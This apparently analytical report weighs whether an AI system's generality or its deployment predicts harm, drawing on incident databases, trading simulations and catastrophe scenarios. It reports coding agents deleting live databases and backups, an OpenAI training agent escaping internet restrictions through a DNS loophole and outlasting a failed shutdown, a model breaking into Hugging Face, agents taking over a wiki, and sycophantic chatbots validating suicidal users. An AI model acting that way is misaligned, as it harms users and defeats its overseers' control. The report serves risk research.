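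This is one of the cleanest comparisons available, because the same model did the same tasks in both arrangements. Results differed by up to a factor of two even though generality and capability were constant. However, the experiment measured ordinary performance, mostly at low stakes, and did not test what happens when the shared agent has a serious fault. A shared agent could therefore perform better on most days but still have a worse worst case.

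### Why generality and correlation are hard to separate

Kim et al. and Ross et al. both found that models with higher general capability make more similar choices. General models also tend to be widely used, and one model can serve many markets. Of the 15 academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and 14 used news as an input.

An analyst comparing harm across systems would therefore have to adjust for correlation as well as scale. But generality might then appear not to matter, even where it was why the models acted alike and why so many people used them.

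Researchers changed the number of agents, the time between decisions and the safeguards while keeping the models the same. Each change had a large effect, which shows that deployment matters a great deal. None of the experiments changed generality while keeping trading skill and deployment the same, so they cannot show that deployment matters more than generality. A fair test would compare a general model with a narrow one that trades equally well, in equal numbers and under the same limits.

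Correlation has a practical advantage as a warning sign because evaluators can measure it before anything goes wrong. They can give several models the same scenarios and count how often the models make the same mistake. Ross and colleagues recommend auditing whole populations of models this way, since testing a single model cannot reveal shared mistakes.

### How far the simulations apply to real markets

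Goldstein argues that experiments on AI traders should transfer to real markets better than experiments on people, because the programs have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. This is reasonable for a program that only looks up numbers in a table, but less convincing for language models. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a famous hoax from 2013 and an invented headline. It sold every time on the invented headline but in only 28% of decisions on the hoax, usually explaining that it recognised the story.

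A realistic test also needs a realistic market. Ross and colleagues simulated a single asset with a known true value, as did Wang and Saxena. In real markets, hedge funds look for mistakes to exploit, and firms switch off programs that lose money. These reactions could stop a crash early, or make it worse if cautious traders withdrew. The wider literature has similar gaps. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 studies that tested trading agents on historical data, in simulations or in live markets, and found that only 47 reported trading costs.

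The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight. Wang and Saxena's 400 agents crashed a market about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to depth, with 1,500 agents enough to crash a market five times deeper. That is about 1% of the AI-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and follow the same model's decisions. Kohli estimates that AI advisers managing 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, but this figure depends heavily on how far each sale is assumed to move prices.

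The basic mechanism is much more plausible, because it has already happened with simpler programs. In April 2013, hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and automated selling briefly cut the value of American shares by $136 billion. The experiments also show that language models can react as those programs did, that different models often react alike, and that limits outside the model can contain the damage.

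Researchers could test these findings on real trading data, but Goldstein points out that they do not know which traders use which algorithms. Brokers could find this out more easily. Robinhood can already count its AI-run accounts, so a regulator could ask it whether those accounts sell the same shares at the same time and which models they use.

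## What incident records can and cannot show

Public databases of AI failures cover far more kinds of system than official investigations do, but they contain only systems that harmed someone or nearly did. Without harmless systems for comparison, researchers cannot use these databases to establish whether generality or deployment predicts harm better. Robinhood, by contrast, can count all its AI-run accounts, including those that never cause trouble.

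### What a fair test would need

A government that wanted to compare the two rankings would start by listing every automated system that a fixed group of hospitals, brokers and public agencies put into use in a given year. Assessors would score each system for generality, scale, coupling, speed and hazard before anyone knew how it would turn out, because a danger tends to look obvious once a system has failed. The government would also choose a measure of severity in advance, such as deaths, or money lost after refunds.

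Several years later, researchers would use half of the systems to estimate how much weight each property deserves, then test the resulting rankings on the other half. If inspectors had time to check only a tenth of the systems, the better ranking would be the one whose top tenth caused more of the harm. The researchers would compare only systems with similar hazards.

A formula for ranking risk must be tested on cases that weren't used to set its weights, because a formula with enough adjustable weights can fit any small set of past cases. With six cases and six weights, it can usually match every outcome exactly, even if the scores are random. A useful test group would have to be large. If 1% of systems caused serious harm each year, 1,000 systems would produce about 50 cases in five years. That might be enough to compare rankings for harm short of catastrophe, but the group would almost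 certainly include no catastrophe.

No published study appears to have done this. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are no validated methods even for monitoring AI systems after deployment. Williams and Yampolskiy designed their scoring scheme for use before a system fails, but Tay had already failed when they scored it. *AI Harmonics* (2025) offers a statistical way to assess AI risks, but its data consist entirely of harmful incidents.

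An easier design would match each harmful system with several harmless ones of the same kind and age, and score them all from documents written before the failure. Medical researchers use such case-control studies for rare diseases. The harmless systems would be hard to find, since organisations have little reason to publish records of software that worked.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in sources, mostly news articles. Its editors group all reports of one event under a single number. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A dangerous robot that a worker unplugs in time belongs in the database, but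 one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a mostly automatic incident monitor. It draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models sort clusters of articles into "incidents" (AI led to harm), "hazards" (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents.

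The tracker run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to label cases from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker had classified 1,600 of these cases. The labels include the system's purpose, whether someone caused the harm intentionally, and a severity score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each type of harm.

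The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that programs that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the reported incidents. Its *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the number of incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

Severity scores are less precise than they look. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but that is a low standard. News reports of incidents often leave out how bad the harm was or what caused it.

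The tracker's categories do not include generality, and a system's purpose is a poor proxy for it. A scammer can clone a voice with a narrow program or make a fake photograph with a general-purpose chatbot, and both cases would count as synthetic media. Simon Mylius, who works on the tracker, told TIME that the database's mixture of technologies makes patterns very difficult to see.

### Counting news coverage

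Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI trading agents could cause a market meltdown if they all acted alike. The OECD monitor logged the warning as a hazard, under the title *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks*. The label fits the OECD's definition, and simulated markets suggest that the concern is reasonable, but nothing had gone wrong. The entry exists because journalists reported a senior official's speech. An analyst who counted hazards and incidents together would give that speech the same weight as a fatal crash.

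The monitor can also count one event several times. It groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a long feature or a report of a lawsuit published months later may become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

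The AI Incident Database has nearly the opposite problem, because one entry can represent thousands of people. The same search found two entries there for 2024 and 12 for 2025, only six of which were individual cases. The estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

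Editors' interests affect the counts too. The database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that fake election videos prompted him to search the country's local news and work backwards. The added entries therefore don't show that AI suddenly became more dangerous in Kosovo.

### Separating danger from use

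A rise in reports can have three causes, which a simple formula separates:

$$R=E\,h\,p$$

The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use the systems, how many harms occur per use, and how likely a harm is to be reported. An incident database supplies only the number of reports. If that number doubles, it could mean that the systems cause twice as many harms per use, that people use them twice as much, or that harms are twice as likely to be reported, perhaps because journalists have become more interested in them.

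Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate E and h for American conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
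| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

On these figures, chatbots became much safer per conversation while doing more harm in total. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's data to every company's chatbots. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

Adoption also explains much of the shift from narrow to general systems in the reports. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the AI Incident Database, which then held 92 incidents, and found malicious intent in only eight. In 2025, malicious actors accounted for 57% of reported risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, 41 belong to groups that mostly involve language models, such as chatbots, agents and invented legal citations.

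ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. If the harm per user and the chance that a harm is reported had both stayed the same, reports about ChatGPT would have risen about sixfold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also links the growing harm from general-purpose AI to its growing adoption. A rise in general systems' share of incident reports is therefore poor evidence that generality itself is dangerous.

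### Harms that rarely become news

Before a harm can enter a database, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone else. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report, and the event has to fit their definition. Differences at each of these six steps compound. If a dramatic event has a 90% chance of passing each step, about 53% of such events reach the database. If a less dramatic event has a 50% chance at each step, fewer than 2% do, so the dramatic event is about 34 times as likely to appear.

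Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody has the money to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Atherton and McGregor likewise warn that harms unfolding as "ordinary administration" may be underrepresented. Even a dramatic error can take years to appear in the database. Maryland police allegedly relied on facial recognition to arrest the wrong woman in 2021, but the case wasn't added until 2026.

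The databases' definitions of AI exclude some systems. The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and the AI Incident Database defines AI by abilities such as prediction and pattern recognition. Australia's debt formula only did arithmetic, so an editor could reasonably leave it out. A comparison of narrow and general systems based on these databases might therefore miss the simple programs that have done some of the most harm.

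### Chatbots and agents

Some of the most serious reports about general-purpose systems involve sycophantic chatbots, which validate users' beliefs even when this is bad for them. An earlier edition of Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT romanticised a Colorado man's suicidal thoughts before his death in November 2025. In another case, Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced a Florida user's delusions before he died by suicide.

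These are allegations, and people who confide in a chatbot about suicide are often already at high risk. To estimate how many deaths chatbots cause, researchers would need to know what would have happened to similar people without chatbots, including people a chatbot persuaded to get help.

Even a low failure rate matters when a system has many users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million weekly users, that is nearly 1.3 million people a week. Mengesha and colleagues infer that about 8% of responses in such conversations were still undesirable at the end of 2025. If each person had one conversation and received one response, that would mean roughly 100,000 undesirable responses a week.

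Generality contributes to harm because people use these chatbots for purposes nobody built them for. In a December 2025 survey, 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information. Of those people, about 72% had used ChatGPT and 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. But generality does not determine how much harm chatbots do. ChatGPT's estimated share of acceptable responses in conversations about suicide rose from about 40% to 92% within six months, while ChatGPT remained just as general. Character.AI, whose companion chatbots serve a narrower purpose, has far fewer users than ChatGPT but also faces lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

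AI agents that can run commands have destroyed data. According to Atherton, an agent at the software company PocketOS was working on a test version of the company's product when it reportedly deleted the live database. Another reportedly deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online community for data specialists, along with the snapshots that could have restored it. Google's Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear temporary files, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop.

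Their generality made these agents attractive for odd jobs that previously needed a person, but how much they could destroy depended on what they had access to. If PocketOS's agent had been able to reach only the test version, the same mistake would have done very little damage, however general the model was. A backup offers little protection if the agent can delete both it and the original. Each case affected one company or household, so deployment scale does not explain the damage.

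### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the agent used a loophole in DNS, the system that converts website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until 1 October. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) notes that this was the company's second halt in three months.

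Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. About 91% of the breach came after the alarm, so faster detection would have made little difference. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff would pause a run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Fortune (2026). After the September breach, OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, Condon reports.

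The model in this case was still in training and had no customers, so a ranking by number of users would have put it near the bottom. A ranking by coupling might have missed it too. The restrictions were designed to separate the model from the internet, so an assessor who relied on the design would have scored its coupling as loose. Its generality, capability and autonomy were better reasons to examine it early.

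No serious damage from this breach has come to light, so it is mainly evidence of what could go wrong. In a more harmful incident in July, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A model with no customers can therefore harm another company. But neither case shows that generality was necessary, since a narrow system built for hacking might have done the same.

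Scale also depends on what an assessor counts. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 of the agents' posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Because the agents served no customers there, a count of users would be zero, even though a count of actions would be high enough to attract attention.

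OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026), and then promised rules for disclosing such events. The MIT tracker classifies only about 2% of incidents as happening before deployment. That figure could mean that training is relatively safe, or that outsiders rarely hear about what goes wrong inside AI companies.

### Six cases side by side

The table below rates three narrow systems and three general ones. Scale is high if a system affected more than 100,000 people, decisions or machines, and low if it affected fewer than 1,000. Coupling is high if the system's output took effect unless someone stopped it, and low if a person had to act on it first. Speed is high if serious harm could happen within an hour, medium if within a day, and low if it would take longer. Hazard is high if a failure could kill people and medium if it could destroy a lot of money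 or data.

| System | Generality | Scale | Coupling | Speed | Hazard | Reversibility | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's trading software | Low | High | High | High | Medium | Partial | Over $460 million lost |
| Robodebt | Low | High | High | Low | Medium | Partial | A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts |
| MCAS | Low | Low | High | High | High | None | 346 deaths |
| PocketOS's coding agent | High | Low | High | High | Medium | Depends on backups | One company's live database |
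| Chatbots in suicide cases | High | High | Low | Low | High | None | Alleged role in several deaths |
| OpenAI's research model | High | Low | High | Medium | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |

Several of these codes are debatable. Knight's scale is coded high because its software made more than 4 million trades, but it would be low if an assessor counted the eight servers instead. Robodebt's hazard is medium if it covers only money and high if it includes the suicides that followed. Two careful assessors could easily produce different tables, much as the experts who rated severity for MIT disagreed.

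Generality does not separate the worst cases from the others. It is high in half of the cases, but only because the table includes three general systems by design. Scale doesn't separate them either, since MCAS has the most recorded deaths and was on fewer than 400 planes. High coupling is more common, appearing in five of the six cases, but it is also found in thermostats, lifts and spam filters, which act unless someone stops them and rarely appear in lists of disasters.

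Suppose a database contains 120 harmful systems, 100 of them tightly coupled and 20 loosely coupled. The risk of each type also depends on how many such systems are in use.

| | Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems in the database | 100 | 20 |
| Share that cause harm if 1,000 of each type are in use | 10% | 2% |
| Share that cause harm if 10,000 tight and 1,000 loose systems are in use | 1% | 2% |

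Tightly coupled systems are five times as likely to cause harm as other systems if the two types are equally common, but half as likely if tightly coupled systems are ten times as common. The database would be identical in both cases. The same problem applies to generality, so neither side can settle the argument by collecting more incident records.

A single case can disprove an absolute claim. MCAS shows that a system can kill hundreds of people without being general, and the Hugging Face breach shows that a system can harm outsiders before anyone has deployed it. To compare rates, researchers also need to know how often similar systems work safely. This information is nearly available for robotaxis, because American operators have to report crashes and Waymo publishes how many miles its cars have driven. But robotaxis all do the same job, so even a complete record of their crashes would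 not show how generality affects risk.

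## Whether large but bounded harms can become a catastrophe

Incident records contain many harms that were large but bounded, meaning they eventually stopped growing and society carried on. A ranking by scale would miss the worst dangers if such harms could never become a catastrophe. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) take that view in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, writing that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes".

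Röttger and colleagues worry about reach, the number of people who use a model, mainly because of bias. A chatbot that slants its answers about politics might nudge each user only slightly, but millions of nudges could shift public opinion. They think such harm is almost certainly happening already, because any reasonably capable model could cause it in ordinary use. They associate catastrophe with the most capable models, which might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They still want regulators to consider reach, because a less severe harm can deserve attention if it is much more likely.

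The claim is convincing within those limits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies a risk as catastrophic once it affects about 10% of the world's population. ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users exceed that share, but giving all of them slightly slanted answers would not be a catastrophe.

But the study considers only the popularity of a single model. It leaves out both the effects of AI as a whole, such as job losses, and the use of models in critical infrastructure, healthcare and finance, where the hazard is greatest. The claim therefore applies to a biased chatbot with 100 million users, but not to a model that controls power stations.

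### How harms could accumulate

Several writers argue that harms too small to be catastrophic individually could add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

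Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts, criminals can break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

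Kasirzadeh says that researchers still need to build and validate models of how such disruptions reinforce each other. A very simple model shows what the hypothesis requires:

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+a-0.2\,D_t\left(1-\frac{D_t}{200}\right)$$

D is the unrepaired damage in a given year, and a is the new damage that arrives each year. The last term is the damage repaired each year. Society repairs almost 20% of the damage each year when there is little of it, but that share shrinks as damage builds up and reaches zero when D is 200.

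If a, the damage added each year, is 8 units, total damage levels off at about 55. If a is 11, damage never levels off, because society can repair at most 10 units a year. If society could always repair 20% of the damage each year, raising a from 8 to 11 would only raise the final level from 40 to 55.

The model also shows how a trigger could work. When a is 8, an undamaged society can recover from a sudden shock of 100, but a society already carrying 55 units of damage cannot, because the shock takes it past 145, where repair no longer keeps up with new damage. People might also mistake a slowdown in damage for stability. When a is 11, damage grows by 11 in the first year but by only 1 a year once it reaches 100.

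The numbers are invented, but they show that the accumulative hypothesis depends on damage making further repair harder, which a long list of AI harms does not establish.

Some evidence supports the early steps in Kasirzadeh's argument. For example, governments in Greece and Poland have used spyware against opponents, and the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. But the claim that such problems would combine worldwide and prevent recovery is supported only by Kasirzadeh's hypothetical scenario. Kasirzadeh also argues that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile, but the trigger in the scenario is an attack on three continents' power supplies, which would be a disaster for any society.

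One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that a collapse would be permanent, since economies and supply chains later recovered. Grey and Segerie cite researchers who consider irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

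This argument does not depend on AI being general, since surveillance software and trading programs can be narrow. Automating so many jobs, however, would probably take AI with a broad range of abilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats the competence of the AI involved as variable and attributes the danger to many systems embedded throughout society.

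The idea is common in academic work. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 documents and concluded that systemic risks tend to build up gradually. It recorded what other researchers had written without judging whether their claims were plausible, so it is not independent evidence for the hypothesis.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to existential catastrophe that needs no trigger. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a brutal dictatorship needs people for its security forces. This dependence has limited how badly institutions can treat people, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the limit would disappear if AI could do the work instead.

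Their argument has six steps, with uneven support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people, but not automatically | Many historical cases in which they stopped doing so |
| They serve people partly because they need human work | Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and states that live on oil revenue can be less responsive to citizens |
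| If AI replaces that work, people lose influence | Mostly a scenario, with oil states as a partial precedent |
| AI pursues existing harmful incentives more effectively | Some evidence, such as algorithms that make online content more addictive |
| Lost influence in one area leads to losses in others | Precedents such as the tobacco industry's use of its wealth to shape laws and attitudes |
| People permanently lose the ability to direct resources or events | A scenario |

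People might not notice the change at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10%. Total pay still rises by two-thirds, but businesses and governments depend on workers much less. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

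A government could tax AI profits and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Oil-rich countries give this reply some support, but Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government has another source of income.

Unlike the accumulative hypothesis, this argument depends on AI having very broad abilities. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to other work. They could not do that if AI were better at nearly all cognitive work. However, no single system would have to be general, since thousands of specialised systems could together replace people. Nor would any system have to seek power or disobey instructions, so an inspector who examined each one separately might find nothing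 wrong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also resist technologies that threaten them, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters did when they demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so the same loss of control is less likely to happen everywhere.

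This is a serious gap in both scenarios, but resistance may fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help governments prevent protests. In the simple model above, resistance would count as repair, which helps only if it keeps pace with the damage. Jedlička also expects AI to provoke major social conflict, which could be dangerous in itself.

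### Financial crises

Finance, which Röttger and colleagues left out, offers better evidence of how one failure leads to others. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe by amplifying familiar weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash.

An example shows why speed matters. Suppose a fund makes $1 million if it and other funds hold their shares through a shock, but loses $20 million if the others sell first. If it sells immediately, it breaks even. The fund should sell whenever the probability of a general sell-off exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If emergency help from a central bank would reduce the loss to $5 million, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%.

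Help that arrives too late does not raise the threshold. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, while officials still respond at human speed. If AI systems predict that help will come too late, they are more likely to sell, which makes a crisis more likely. Funds that use the same model may also reach the threshold at the same time. But AI can calm a market, because a system that predicts a shock will be temporary will hold its shares or buy more.

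Experiments support part of this account. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave 15 language-model agents deposits in a simulated bank and let them decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank could survive if enough of them kept their money in, but withdrawals could force it to sell assets at a discount. The bank failed in 77% of runs across seven models, although nobody had told the agents to cause trouble. In a similar test, where lenders chose whether to renew a loan, 83% of runs ended in failure.

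When depositors could form coalitions and make binding promises to leave their money in the bank, the failure rate fell to 26%. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which failure was possible, and the simulation had no central bank. The results therefore show that cautious agents can together cause a bank run, but not how often real banks would fail.

Market trouble can reach the rest of the economy by making it harder or more expensive to borrow. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* includes this step in its account of AI trading, but treats more advanced AI strategies as a possible future use. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations to test whether AI agents would sell together in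 a crisis, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

A crisis of this kind does not require general systems. Danielsson points out that programme trading contributed to the 1987 crash, and that in August 2007 funds with the same strategies sold at the same time. General-purpose models could make such episodes more likely if many firms rely on the same few models.

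Even a severe financial crisis would usually fall short of catastrophe. Danielsson puts the lost output from a crisis in the trillions of dollars, but economies have recovered from such losses before. Theory, experiments and past events support the idea that AI trading could cause a crisis, but the idea that a crisis could lead to the collapse of civilisation still depends on a scenario like Kasirzadeh's.

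### Extrapolating to the worst case

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides one possible path from an AI failure to an existential catastrophe into six transitions, including harm spreading, people failing to stop it, and recovery failing. It argues that evidence for one transition does not automatically support the next.

Suppose researchers put the probability of each of the first three transitions at 90%, but can only place each of the last three between 1% and 30%. If each estimate assumes that the earlier transitions have happened, the probability of the whole sequence ranges from less than one in a million to about 2%. Most incident records and investigations concern the first three transitions, and better evidence about those would hardly narrow the range.

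Large harms may also have different causes from small ones. Danielsson suggests that financial institutions pursue profit on perhaps 999 days in 1,000 and care mainly about survival on the remaining day. Ten years of data would give a trading model only two or three such days to learn from. A bank that has survived many cyberattacks may likewise underestimate how much more damage the same attack could do during a financial crisis.

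When small and large harms do have the same cause, their frequencies can be informative. Many kinds of loss are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are rare but much more common than they would be for something like human height. A simple heavy-tailed formula gives the probability that a loss X of at least $1 million exceeds some larger amount x, in millions:

$$P(X>x)=x^{-\alpha}$$

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The table shows how often large losses occur if there are 1,000 losses of at least $1 million every year.

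| α | Above $10 million | Above $100 million | Above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 a year | 10 a year | 1 a year |
| 1.5 | 32 a year | 1 a year | 1 in 32 years |
| 2 | 10 a year | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1,000 years |

An analyst could estimate α from the many moderate losses and use it to predict somewhat larger ones. A small error in α matters more as the predicted losses get larger. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of ten at $10 million and by a factor of a thousand at $1 billion.

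Safeguards make past losses harder to interpret, because the size of a loss partly depends on how well people limited it. Citigroup's $48 million loss, for example, is a poor guide to what its trader's mistake would have cost without automatic limits. Refunds similarly reduced the final cost of Robodebt to its victims.

Suppose α is 1 and safeguards normally stop any loss at $10 million. They would then have to stop 100 losses a year. If they failed in one case in 100, a loss above $1 billion would occur about once a century. A ten-year record would have only about a 10% chance of containing one, so the safeguards could look much more reliable than they were.

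Extrapolating from past harms can also overestimate the worst case, because some harms have physical limits. A curve fitted to deaths in past plane crashes might, if extended far enough, predict a crash that kills 10,000 passengers, but no airliner carries that many.

Extrapolation is most reasonable when the predicted harm is not much larger than the observed one and comes from the same kind of failure. If CrowdStrike had served twice as many customers, its faulty update would probably have crashed about twice as many computers. But that outage is no basis for estimating how likely an AI system is to deceive the people overseeing it, because the cause would be completely different.

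### Whether institutions would survive to repair the damage

In most documented cases, someone outside the automated system limited the damage. Officers checked missile warnings against other sensors, Australians challenged false debts in court, and technicians repaired crashed computers one by one. This is the best reason to expect that even very large harms will remain bounded, because a program that issues false debts does not usually disable the courts too.

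People who prioritize general systems can accept all of this and still expect a different outcome in future. A general system that sought power, as Carlsmith fears, would have a reason to weaken the institutions that could stop it, so past recoveries would be a poor guide.

Such a system could also choose when to attack. If financial markets are in crisis on 1% of days, an accidental failure has a 1% chance of happening on one of them. An attacker who can wait will strike during a crisis almost every time. Danielsson makes this point about hostile governments, which can detect financial stress from public signs such as volatile prices. An attack on payment systems during a crisis could prevent a central bank from getting emergency money to the banks that need it.

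People could plan such an attack themselves and carry it out with specialised hacking tools, so the danger to institutions is not unique to general AI. A general system acting on its own would add the possibility of an attacker that nobody intended to create, but there is no example yet of one disabling the institutions a society needs in order to recover.

Widespread use of a model could weaken those institutions even without an attacker. Danielsson expects financial regulators to rely on many of the same AI models as the firms they supervise. If a model fails to detect a danger, regulators and firms may both miss it, and their agreement may make everyone more confident. Counting users would not reveal this problem, because a model with a few hundred users at central banks and regulators could matter more to a society's recovery than one that helps 100 million people write emails.

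## How laws and safety frameworks rank systems, and the alternatives

The main AI laws rank how much attention systems need by what people use them for or by how much computation went into training them. They do not measure how much a society's recovery depends on a particular model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. It classifies the risk of AI systems by their use. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers or reclaiming public benefits. A very narrow program can therefore be high-risk, even if few people use it.

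Australia's debt formula might still have fallen outside the Act. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but according to the Act's introduction, "AI system" should not include programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. The Dutch fraud model fits the definition much better, because parts of it learned from data. The Act also exempts purely military systems, and Annex III does not include share trading.

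The second track covers general-purpose models, which the Act defines partly by their "significant generality" and their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act treats such a model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. That much computation would take 10,000 chips about 29 days if each performed 400 trillion operations a second. The developer of a model in this category must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

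The Commission can also add models below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII such as benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. The criteria also cover a model's reach, including its number of registered end-users and its impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

On this track, a model must be general to qualify, and qualifying models are then ranked mostly by computation. A developer could spend 10^27 operations on a chess engine without making it a general-purpose model.

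The two tracks also have very different timetables, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* sets out as of October 2026:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

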